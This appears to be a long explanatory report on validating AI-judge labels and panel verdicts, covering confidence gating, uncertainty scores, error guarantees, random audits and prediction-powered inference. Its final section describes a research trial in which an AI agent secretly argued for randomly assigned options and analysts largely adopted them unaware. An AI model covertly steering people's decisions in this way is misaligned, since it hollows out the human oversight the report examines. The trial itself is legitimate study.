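Systems without an "insufficient evidence" option often record a doubtful "yes" as a "no". Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) measured the effect of this in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*. Two models had to match each garbled description from payment records to one of 19 to 21 candidate businesses, or answer that none matched. Experts had labelled all 2,000 cases.

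The system accepted a match if both models chose the same business with a stated confidence of at least 0.86. It accepted "no match" if neither model made an acceptable choice with a confidence of at least 0.80. The remaining 367 cases went unlabelled. Of the 1,633 labels that the system accepted, 96.9% agreed with the experts, but the two types of label differed:

| Accepted label | Number | Wrong | Share correct |
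|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Match | 938 | 5 | 99.5% |
| No match | 695 | 46 | 93.4% |

Raising the second threshold to 0.86 as well turned more low-confidence matches into "no match", even though a higher threshold seems stricter. This added 64 labels, 40 of them wrong. A public body would make the same mistake if it automatically cleared every supplier report with a low-confidence mark.

No confidence threshold could remove the 46 wrong "no match" labels. In 43 of them, both models had explicitly answered that nothing matched, and in the other three, lowering the threshold to zero made no difference. A reviewer who checked only the 367 unresolved cases would miss all 46.

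Stated confidence helped identify wrong labels among the matches. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.70 to 0.86 removed 162 labels, 4% of which were wrong, compared with 0.5% of those that remained. Huang and colleagues sensibly treat stated confidence as a rank rather than a probability.

Requiring agreement raised the share of correct labels by about two percentage points over either model alone. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 1,983 cases, 96.6% of them correctly, so one better model was about as accurate as the pair and left far fewer cases unresolved. The pair's main advantage was that it could run on the company's own computers, without sending merchant records elsewhere.

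### Finding doubt behind a unanimous vote

Two unanimous votes can hide different amounts of hesitation. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use this to rank a panel's verdicts without labels. Their score, SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk), starts from each model's token probability for the first of two possible answers. It breaks the log-odds of that probability into parts:

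$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}$$

Here $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference on case $i$, $a_j$ is how closely model $j$ follows it, and $b_j$ is that model's general lean towards the first answer. The next two terms describe what happens under a changed condition $c$, such as showing the answers in reverse order. The shift common to all models is $\delta_c$, and $\kappa_{jc}$ is model $j$'s departure from it. The last term is noise. For each case, the method predicts every model's probability from the responses of the others, then calculates three signals:

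- Preference uncertainty, $U$, is high when the average prediction is close to even.
- Measurement cross-entropy, $C$, is high when a model is unsure or confidently departs from what the other models' responses predict.
- Perturbation sensitivity, $S$, is high when reversing the answers or changing the rubric would be likely to shift the models' probabilities.

The third signal is less direct than checking whether a verdict changes. It takes the effect of each change across all cases and applies it to the panel's preference on a given case, so the signal tends to be high where that preference is weak.

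Each signal becomes a percentile, $z$, relative to a set of unlabelled cases, and the three combine into one score:

$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \left[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\right]^{1/3}$$

In one case, four of five models chose the wrong answer. The signal percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which give a score of 0.955 out of a maximum of 1. A single extreme signal can also produce a high score. In another case, the panel unanimously chose the wrong answer, and $U$ and $C$ were unremarkable, but $S$ was near the top of its range and the score was 0.967.

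Percentiles make the signals comparable, but they don't show how accurate the panel is overall. They would be spread in much the same way whether the panel was right on every case or on half of them. SCUR can therefore help reviewers decide which verdicts to review first, but not how many need review.

Ba and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks by accepting the lowest-risk half of the verdicts. Predictive entropy was the best baseline on average. It averages the models' token probabilities and measures how close the result is to even.

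| Benchmark | Error, all verdicts | Error in accepted half, predictive entropy | Error in accepted half, SCUR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 34.3% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (human preferences) | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% |
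| Average | 26.9% | 17.4% | 14.7% |

The simple baseline provides most of the improvement over accepting verdicts at random. SCUR's further gain of 2.7 points depends partly on two small benchmarks, which count as much in the average as the large ones. The LLMEval² test sets had only 40 cases, so a difference of three points in the accepted half is less than one error. On the three large benchmarks alone, the average error falls from 13.0% to 11.2%. Two of those three had no reversed or reworded versions, so SCUR could not use its third signal.

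Among cases where at least 80% of the models chose the same answer, SCUR separated right from wrong verdicts better than every baseline on all five benchmarks. In a stricter test, Ba and colleagues compared only cases with identical votes from the same models, so counting votes could do no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50). SCUR reached 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the best alternative. Token probabilities therefore contain information about errors that the votes do not.

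SCUR can't detect an error that every model makes confidently. Suppose the name of a notorious region leads all the models to label a clean supplier as of concern. If each model strongly prefers that verdict, their probabilities match, and rewording the rubric changes little, then all three signals are low and the false alarm goes into the accepted half. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when the models share errors or biases, and that in high-stakes settings the score should only help set priorities for human review.

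### Combining disagreement with stated confidence

The confidence-diversity framework of Zhao and Liu needs only verdicts and stated confidence, so it works with models that don't reveal token probabilities. It measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of models that chose answer $i$. With five models, $H$ is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for four to one, and 0.97 for three to two. The quality score is $Q = -w_1 H + w_2 c$, where $c$ is the average stated confidence and the weights set how much each measure counts. Both measures are on a common scale.

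Zhao and Liu report that choosing the best weights improved the prediction of accuracy by up to 114%. That figure compares the combined score with stated confidence alone on Supreme Court cases, where the correlation with accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.24. Disagreement alone reached 0.20, and equal weights also gave 0.24. A correlation of 0.24 is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in whether verdicts were right. Finding the best weights required the true answers, so this part of the method isn't label-free.

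The researchers then divided cases into three tiers and assumed that people would check 15% of the best tier, 60% of the middle one and 95% of the worst. This saved 44% to 47% of the work of checking everything. The ranking worked as intended for court cases and news articles, but not for medical records:

| Tier of medical records | Cases | Verdicts correct | Share checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
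| High | 410 | 86% | 15% |
| Middle | 261 | 33% | 60% |
| Low | 329 | 57% | 95% |

The middle tier was much less accurate than the low tier, but reviewers would check it less. If they corrected every error they saw, about 125 of the 373 errors would remain. Checking the same number of records at random would leave about 175, so the tiers still help. However, discovering that the middle tier was misplaced required knowing the right answers.

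### Guarantees from labelled cases

With some labelled cases, an organisation can turn a ranking into a limit on errors. It chooses a confidence threshold, accepts the verdicts above it, and counts how many accepted verdicts contradict the labels. If $w$ of $m$ accepted cases are wrong, the upper limit on the true error rate, $R$, is the solution of:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{w}\binom{m}{k}R^k(1-R)^{m-k} = \delta$$

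The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, 4 errors among 100 accepted cases give an upper limit of 8.9%, and 5 errors give 10.2%. An organisation that wants at most 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong can therefore tolerate 4 errors in this sample, but not 5.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the most convenient one would make the calculation unreliable, since one might pass by luck. Jung and colleagues avoided this in 2024 by starting with the strictest threshold and loosening it step by step until the limit exceeded the target. They used 500 pairs of summaries with human preferences and aimed for 90% agreement with people. Their system accepted 56% of new cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with its guaranteed success rate of 90%. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its token probability was at least 0.9 met the target in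 only 42% of the splits.

In one study, researchers measured a model's confidence by how consistently it answered across five prompts, each with examples of a different person's preferences. They averaged the resulting probabilities to get a confidence score. For GPT-4 Turbo, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 to 10 percentage points on a set of chatbot answers. The system's guarantee of agreement with people came from human labels, so it would have held even with a poor measure of confidence, but the system would have had to reject more cases.

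SCOPE, a 2026 method by Badshah and colleagues, uses labelled verdicts to set its confidence threshold. If the target is 10% errors, each correct accepted verdict in the labelled set adds 0.1 to a total, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. To measure confidence, SCOPE shows each pair of answers in both orders and averages the token probabilities. On the three benchmarks, accepting every verdict gave error rates of 12% to 27%. With SCOPE, the error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and the method accepted 25% to 98% of verdicts, depending on the model and benchmark.

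SCOPE's budget would allow 9 errors among 100 accepted cases, while the earlier calculation allows only 4. SCOPE keeps the error rate below 10% on average over many possible labelled sets, so an organisation with an unlucky set could exceed that rate. The earlier calculation is stricter because it makes exceeding 10% unlikely for the set the organisation actually has.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the same team (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a second method, in which a model judges whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web and judges again. If its uncertainty is still above a second threshold, it gives no verdict. With a 20% limit on errors, one model accepted about 45% of its verdicts on trivia questions without a search. A search can add evidence from a new origin, which a second reading of the same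 text can't do.

The paper's proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure tries many pairs on the labelled cases and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues also report a more conservative version that corrects for this search. An organisation that needs the guarantee should use the corrected version or test the chosen thresholds on fresh labels.

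These guarantees limit disagreement with the labels, which may be wrong. They also hold only if the labelled cases resemble future ones. A threshold set on reports about clothing factories might not work for reports about fishing fleets, and the guarantee does not include a way to detect that the reports have changed.

A model can also meet a limit on the overall error rate while making the errors that matter most. One that clears every supplier report would meet a 10% target but miss all 500 real concerns. The public body therefore needs separate error limits for marks and clearances, much as Huang and colleagues needed separate thresholds. If it investigated even 100 randomly chosen marks from the 792 unanimous ones in the dependent version, it would find a real problem in about 40 and learn that the panel's agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

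## Flagged cases and random checks

Most organisations spend their reviewers' time on flagged cases, such as those with a split vote, a low confidence score or a high SCUR score. In a random check, a person judges a case chosen by chance, whether or not it looked doubtful.

Organisations can use flags to find errors, and random checks to estimate how many errors there are. If the models tend to disagree or show low confidence where they are wrong, an hour spent on flagged cases corrects far more errors than an hour spent on random ones. But reviewing only flagged cases can't show whether the models have this tendency, because nobody checks the rest.

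### Reviewing only the split cases

Suppose the public body accepts every unanimous verdict and sends every split case to a reviewer who always finds the right answer. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the results are a best case. Without review, the public body would follow the majority of the three models.

| | Independent errors | Dependent version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Split cases to review | 2,805 | 1,483 |
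| Errors if the majority decides | 318 | 613 |
| Errors that review corrects | 304 | 86 |
| Errors that remain | 14 | 527 |

Reviewing the split cases corrects 96% of the errors when errors are independent, but 14% in the dependent version. The 527 errors that remain in the dependent version are all in unanimous cases, where the models wrongly marked 476 clean reports and missed 51 concerning ones.

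The dependent panel splits about half as often, which saves the public body more than 1,300 reviews. But the remaining reviews produce one correction for every 17 instead of one for every nine.

Some split cases are much more worth reviewing than others. In the dependent version, 71 of the 86 errors are among the 190 reports that two models marked, and 15 are among the 1,294 that one model marked. A public body short of staff could review just the 190, but it would then miss those 15 errors, which are all real concerns that the majority would clear, and the workers in those factories would be worse off.

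### Fifty checks of unanimous marks

If reviewers checked 50 of the 792 unanimous marks at random, they would confirm about 20. They would confirm about 48 if the models' errors were independent. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap, so 50 checks are enough to reject the claim that a unanimous mark is right 96% of the time. The checks give only a rough estimate of the true share, because 20 out of 50 is compatible with anything from about 28% to 54%.

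Even this rough figure gives the reviewers a reason, which the votes alone did not, to change where they spend their time. Reading all 982 reports that at least two models marked would correct 547 of the 613 errors. Reading the 1,483 split cases would take about 50% longer and correct 86.

Rereading a misleading report won't uncover the truth, so to check these 50 cases the public body needs outside evidence, such as an inspection or interviews with workers. This is expensive, but 50 proper investigations are more useful here than several hundred rereadings.

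The sample also has to stay random until the inspections are finished. Suppose ten of the 50 factories refuse entry and inspectors confirm a problem at 16 of the other 40. The public body can't just report 40%, because factories with something to hide may be the most likely to refuse. Between 16 and 26 of the 50 factories have a problem. Replacing the ten with more cooperative factories would hide this uncertainty without reducing it.

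### When the checks find nothing

Missed concerns are much harder to estimate because they are rare. All three models clear 7,724 reports in the dependent version, and 51 of these are of concern. Three hundred random checks would find about two of them on average, but the chance of finding none is:

$$\left(1-\frac{51}{7{,}724}\right)^{300} \approx 0.14$$

One time in seven, then, the public body would do 300 investigations, find no missed concerns and perhaps conclude that there are none. The rule of three guards against this conclusion. If $n$ random checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from asking which error rate $p$ would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

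$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean checks, the limit is 1%, or 77 of the 7,724 cleared reports. That is more than the 51 the models missed, so the rule would not have falsely reassured the public body. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or about eight reports, would take nearly 3,000 checks.

If the 300 checks find two missed concerns, the best estimate is 51 in the whole group of 7,724, and the upper limit rises to about 160. This result is more informative than a clean sample because the staff now have two examples to study. If both reports describe confiscated passports as "document storage", the public body can search the whole group for similar phrases and flag the matches. Random checks alone would find the rest very slowly, at about 150 investigations for each missed concern.

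### Sampling each group separately

To estimate the total number of concerning reports, the public body could check 500 reports from the whole collection at random. But about 386 of these would be reports that every model cleared, and fewer than ten would be reports that two models marked. It is usually better to divide the reports into groups, which statisticians call strata, and choose how many to check in each. Every checked report then gets a weight equal to the number of reports it represents. With 500 checks, a typical result would be:

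| Verdicts | Reports | Checked | Of concern | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three mark | 792 | 50 | 20 | 15.8 | 317 |
| Two mark, one clears | 190 | 50 | 31 | 3.8 | 118 |
| One marks, two clear | 1,294 | 100 | 1 | 12.9 | 13 |
| All three clear | 7,724 | 300 | 2 | 25.7 | 51 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 54 | | 499 |

The weighted estimate is 499 concerning reports, and the true number is 500. Someone who forgot the weights would see 54 concerning reports among the 500 checked and conclude that 10.8% of the collection is of concern, more than twice the true share. The weighted estimate's margin of error is about 130 reports either way, compared with about 190 for 500 checks spread at random over the whole collection. Much of the uncertainty comes from the cleared reports, where finding one more concerning report would raise the estimate by 26.

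*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) used this design to test a model that scored public documents about code-writing AI systems from 0 to 5 on how much evidence they gave on topics such as fair wages and consent. Two annotators scored 230 of the 1,447 document-topic pairs without seeing the model's scores. The researchers sampled pairs by document type and score level, then gave more weight to pairs that had been less likely to be chosen. They estimated that the model gives exactly the same score as a person 76% of the time.

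Both annotators scored 80 of the combinations, so Xu and colleagues could also compare the model with a second human reader. The annotators matched each other exactly 79% of the time, and the model matched them 69% of the time. On a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, the model's agreement was 0.08 lower, which was not statistically significant. But with only 80 cases, the data are compatible with a shortfall of up to 0.19, so they don't show that the model is as good as a second reader.

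### What flags have found

In a study of AI "skills", which are packages of instructions for AI agents, flags worked well for the errors they could detect. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, had Claude Opus 4.8 read 1,220 records of how developers had modified published skills. The model chose from 46 labels for types of change and rated its confidence in each one it chose as high, medium or low. Two researchers reviewed all 35 records with a low-confidence label and 293 random records. They removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence labels.

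In the random records, by contrast, the researchers removed 30 labels but added 136 that the model had left out. A confidence score can't flag an omission, because there is no label to score. Reviewing only the low-confidence labels would have suggested that the model applied too many labels, when its main fault was applying too few.

Wu and colleagues kept the model's labels for the 902 records that nobody reviewed. At the rate in the random sample, these records are missing about 420 labels. The resulting frequencies seem more likely to be too low than too high, because in the random sample the model assigned about 730 labels and the reviewers ended up with about 840. The researchers instead describe the frequencies as slight overestimates, because about 4% of the model's labels were wrong. The reviewers also worked from the model's labels, so the measured error rate is a lower bound, as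 the researchers acknowledge for the wrong labels.

In a study of clinical-trial documents, low confidence was a much weaker sign of error. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, needed reference labels for details such as doses and visit schedules in 23 trial protocols. For each detail, GPT-5 compared one human answer with two from other models, then gave a final answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Experts confirmed 35 of the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and all 24 picked at random from the rest.

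Babaeipour and colleagues, who work for the extraction system's developer, conclude that their labels are about as accurate as fully manual double-blind ones. Twenty-four checks are too few to support this, even with no errors among them. By the rule of three, up to one in eight of the remaining answers could still be wrong, the same rate as among the 40 low-confidence answers. It's also unclear whether low confidence predicted errors. If the five errors had fallen at random among the 64 reviewed answers, all five would have landed in the low-confidence group about 9% of the time.

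A third study found that about half of its flags were false alarms. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a test environment where AI agents handle requests from simulated customers. A language model plays the customer and should not invent details such as an order number. To check whether it did, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read 19,390 of the customer's replies and debated the ones on which they disagreed. They labelled 18,106 replies "grounded" and 1,227 "ungrounded", meaning that the reply contained a contradiction or an unsupported claim that mattered to the task. The other 57 remained unresolved.

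Two reviewers then judged 120 replies, 60 with each label, without seeing the labels. Both confirmed all 60 replies labeled grounded, but they confirmed only 32 and 30 of those labeled ungrounded. After discussing their disagreements, they confirmed 34. False alarms at this rate are tolerable if the flags are used only to choose replies for a person to check, but they would badly distort a count of ungrounded replies.

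The sample can correct that count. Of the 120 reviewed replies, 34 (28%) were ungrounded, but this doesn't estimate the overall share because the researchers took equal numbers from two groups of very different sizes. Weighting each group by its size gives about 695 ungrounded replies, or 3.6% of the total, instead of the models' 6.3%. The larger uncertainty is in the grounded group. Li and colleagues warn that 60 confirmations don't prove all 18,106 labels right. By the rule of three, up to about 900 of them could be wrong, which would raise the true share of ungrounded replies to as much as 8%.

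### Monitoring systems in use

The social media platform Pinterest combines risk scores with random selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, $s$, and the system counts its views that day, $C$. The item's chance of selection is proportional to:

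$$w = C\,(s + \epsilon)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ gives even items with almost no apparent risk some chance of selection. A language model then labels the selected items, and the estimate weights each one in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. This weighting keeps the oversampling of risky items from inflating the result. An ordinary flagging rule gives unflagged cases no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

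Using the risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples. In a simulation, a much worse risk model barely changed the average estimate but widened its margin of error by 63%. The margin nearly tripled when Dobi and colleagues relied more heavily on the scores by raising them to the fourth power, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled had very large weights and dominated the estimate.

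The sampling can be perfect and the estimate still wrong if the language model mislabels items. Pinterest therefore sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to measure the model's errors. If $s$ now stands for the model's sensitivity, $f$ for the share of clean items it wrongly marks and $\pi$ for the true prevalence, the share of items it marks is $m = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$. Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for screening tests:

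$$\pi = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

In the supplier example, one model marks 13.5% of the reports, so the corrected prevalence is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), which is 5%. But this estimate is very sensitive to errors in $f$. If the public body believed that the model wrongly marks 8% of clean reports instead of 10%, it would estimate a prevalence of 7.6%, and if it believed 12%, it would estimate 2.2%.

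False marks matter more when violations are very rare. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, a violation accounts for 0.1% of views and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of clean content, so about half of what it marks is a false alarm. To keep the main figure simple, Pinterest reports it uncorrected unless $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured level or the model's bias approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect.

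A threshold of a tenth of the measured level is sensible but hard to verify. If the measured level is 0.1%, $f$ has to be below 0.01%. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 30,000 clean items without finding a single false mark to show this. Pinterest doesn't publish its actual levels, so outsiders can't tell how close its figures come to the threshold.

Dobi and colleagues are also suspicious of sudden rises, since false marks push the estimate up when violations are rare. After an alert, the model relabels the same items and experts examine the marked items that affect the estimate most. This is a good way to catch false marks, but it would not catch a model that had started to miss violations, because the model would not have marked those items. A sudden fall therefore deserves a check of the unmarked items.

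Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that Microsoft's search engine Bing had used language models since late 2022 to label how well web pages answered searches. Every week, trained assessors relabelled a sample of recent cases, stratified by type, and a specialist team investigated any change in how often or where the assessors disagreed with the model. Large changes were rare, and the team sided with the model as often as with the assessors. The model also regularly relabelled a fixed set of searches, and a change in those labels would have pointed to a fault.

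Both of Bing's routines detect change, so neither the disagreement rate nor the results on the fixed set would have moved if the model had made the same mistake every week from the start. Bing could catch constant errors separately because it also collected judgments from people who had made the searches themselves and knew what they were looking for. In the supplier example, only an investigation could provide a comparable check.

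### Correcting a total with a small human sample

The Rogan–Gladen correction requires separate estimates of two error rates. A more direct method is to take the panel's total and adjust it by the average error in a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues named this prediction-powered inference in a 2023 paper in *Science*, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites. For $N$ reports, of which people check $n$ at random, the estimate is:

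$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - m_j)$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the panel's majority marks a report and 0 if it doesn't, and $y$ is the human verdict in the same form. In the dependent version, the majority marks 982 reports, or 9.8%. Among 500 random checks, people would typically find 27 false marks and 3 missed concerns. That is a net 24 marks too many, or 4.8% of the sample, and subtracting this from 9.8% gives 5.0%.

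The method doesn't assume that the models' errors are independent or even that the models are any good. With a random sample and correct human labels, the estimate is right on average however strange the panel's errors are. A better panel only makes it more precise. A poor panel can make it less precise than ignoring the models altogether, as happens here:

| Use of 500 checks in the dependent version | Approximate 95% margin |
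|---|---:|
| Random sample, human labels only | ±190 reports |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±210 reports |
| The same, with the panel's verdicts scaled down | ±150 reports |
| Separate samples for each voting pattern | ±130 reports |

The basic version does worse than human labels alone because the panel is wrong on 6.1% of the reports, while only 5% are of concern. With independent errors, it would have a margin of about 155. A 2024 refinement called PPI++ avoids the problem by multiplying the panel's verdicts by a weight estimated from the data. The best weight here is about 0.44. If the panel's verdicts were useless, the weight would fall towards zero and the estimate would rely on the human labels alone.

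Sampling by voting pattern does slightly better still, partly because it separates unanimous marks from two-to-one marks. Both count as 1 in the majority vote, but the proportion of real concerns differs between them. Sampling by pattern also puts more checks where the answer is uncertain. An organisation that already has a simple random sample can still apply PPI++ to it.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) distinguishes prediction-powered inference, which uses a model's verdicts without describing the model's reliability, from methods such as Rogan–Gladen that depend on its error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, place both in one mathematical framework and derive conditions under which prediction-powered methods are strictly more precise in large samples. A practical advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that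 an organisation can take error rates from an earlier collection, but this is risky because error rates, like confidence thresholds, may not carry over to a different kind of report.

All these methods correct a total but not the individual verdicts. The public body would learn that about 500 of its reports are of concern, which would help it plan inspections and report honestly to the public, but it still wouldn't know which of the 982 marked suppliers are innocent.

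### When the human labels are disputed

Prediction-powered inference estimates how many reports the reviewers would mark if they read all 10,000, so any consistent errors they make carry over into the estimate. Suppose the reviewers only reread the supplier reports. Like the models, they miss the 50 concerning reports that use euphemisms, and they believe half of the 475 shared false alarms. The corrected estimate would then be about 690 instead of 500. More checks would narrow the margin around 690, making the public body more certain of a wrong number.

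Human labels can contain many errors where models dispute them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini judge whether news summaries were faithful to their articles. The summaries came from two existing sets that experts had already labeled for faithfulness. Where both models contradicted the original label, two adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one set and 55 of 63 from the other.

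These figures probably overstate how often the models were right. The adjudicators saw the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote of five labels, two of them from the models, decided the case. In the larger set, Atasoy and colleagues reviewed the first 100 of 242 disputed cases and assumed the other 142 would turn out the same way. A random sample of 100 would have justified this assumption much better.

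Disputed human labels were much more often right in a study of cybersecurity tests. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker with access to a search engine examined 998 of them. It found the official answer wrong in 24% and the flag mistaken in 65%. The checker is fallible, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say which rate is more typical. But when models agree with each other and disagree with a human label, an organisation can't assume that either the models or the label is right.

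Rechecking only the disputed labels also makes models look better than they are. In the smaller set of summaries, the adjudicators' changes raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 88% to 96%. Nobody rechecked the 194 summaries on which both models and the original label agreed, so any mistake that all three shared still counts as a success. Berriche and colleagues avoid a similar error by noting that 24% is the share of flags that were correct, not the share of wrong answers in the tests. To estimate the share of wrong answers, they would also have needed to check a random sample of undisputed questions.

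Before correcting a total, an organisation should have two people independently label at least part of the random sample without seeing the models' verdicts. If they disagree because one of them missed something, they can settle the case by looking again or finding more evidence. If they disagree because the question has more than one reasonable answer, the organisation can record the share of readers who say yes. Prediction-powered inference works equally well with a label of 0.5, and the result is the average share of readers who would mark a report.

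When a decision needs a definite count, the organisation should calculate it twice, first counting every unresolved case as a concern and then counting them all as clean. If 10 of 500 random checks remain in dispute, the two estimates differ by 2% of the collection, or 200 supplier reports. This gap equals the margin of error on one side of the estimate. Checking more reports would shrink the margin of error, but the gap would remain until someone investigated the disputed suppliers or wrote a clearer definition of forced labour.

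## How people review a score they have been shown

A random check can correct a panel's total only if the reviewer's verdict is independent of the panel's. In many organisations the verdict is not independent, because the reviewer sees the panel's score on opening the case. In several experiments, people adopted what a machine had shown them, often without noticing, though the size of the effect varied widely between tasks.

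### Review and approval

A person has reviewed a score if there was a fair chance they would have objected to a wrong one. Someone who would have signed the form whatever the score was has only approved it. The file looks the same in both cases, with a name, a date and a tick.

What separates the two is how often the person accepts right verdicts compared with wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a confirmation multiplies the odds that a verdict is right by:

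$$\frac{P(\text{confirm} \mid \text{verdict right})}{P(\text{confirm} \mid \text{verdict wrong})}$$

If a reviewer accepts every correct verdict and 10% of wrong ones, their confirmation multiplies the odds that a verdict is correct by 10. If they accept 80% of wrong ones, it multiplies those odds by only 1.25. Confirmation from a reviewer who accepts everything is not evidence that a verdict is correct, because it leaves the odds unchanged.

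How often reviewers overrule a model doesn't show how well they judge its verdicts. A reviewer could overrule a third of them at random and add no information, or overrule none because the batch had no mistakes. The reviewers at the "la Caixa" Foundation were willing to disagree with the models and rescued about a third of the marked proposals, but nobody knows whether they picked the right ones.

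Duke Health's *Comment* lists knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene as the conditions for effective oversight of medical AI. Even a conscientious reviewer will mostly approve if they have only 30 seconds per supplier report, because that isn't enough time to assess it.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift towards the first number or opinion they encounter. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 and that it also occurs without machines. In a meeting, for example, the first figure mentioned tends to pull later ones towards it.

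Seeing a number can sway experts as well as novices. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listing price influenced their valuations as much as it influenced those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgment.

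Automation bias is accepting a machine's output that one's own judgment or the evidence would have led one to reject. It comes from trust in the machine, so it should weaken if the reviewer believes a colleague produced the score, whereas anchoring should not. The two often occur together, and most experiments with AI advice can't separate them.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Most research on reliance uses tasks with a right answer, so that researchers can count how often people accept bad advice. Organisations that score without ground truth need to know what happens when two answers are defensible. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial of this question. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it in October 2026.

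Fifty analysts each spent about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. All of them practised causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what an intervention has changed. Their client was an invented farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but it had not said what it meant by productivity. The analysts therefore had five decisions to make, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with the two options for each:

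| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between the groups | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

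A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data were clearly against it. According to KIberblick, none of the analysts guessed that anyone had set the agent's position in advance.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. That figure overstates the agent's influence, because an analyst who ignored the agent would still match a coin flip half the time. A better measure is that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The same difference would appear if the agent had settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts had made the other 28% by themselves.

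Much of this influence fell on analysts who had no opinion yet. KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and that on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even among analysts who had already chosen a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. But the trial had only 50 analysts, so it could have detected only large differences between such groups.

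Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent in at least one answer.

The last two figures are less damning than they look, because there are only so many good reasons for measuring yield per hectare, and an analyst who had thought of the measure independently would have given some of the same ones. People also don't usually say where they first heard the reasons they give for a decision. Still, an organisation would have learned very little from these written reasons about whether its reviewers thought for themselves, because a reason borrowed from the agent reads just like an original one.

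### From small choices to the recommendation

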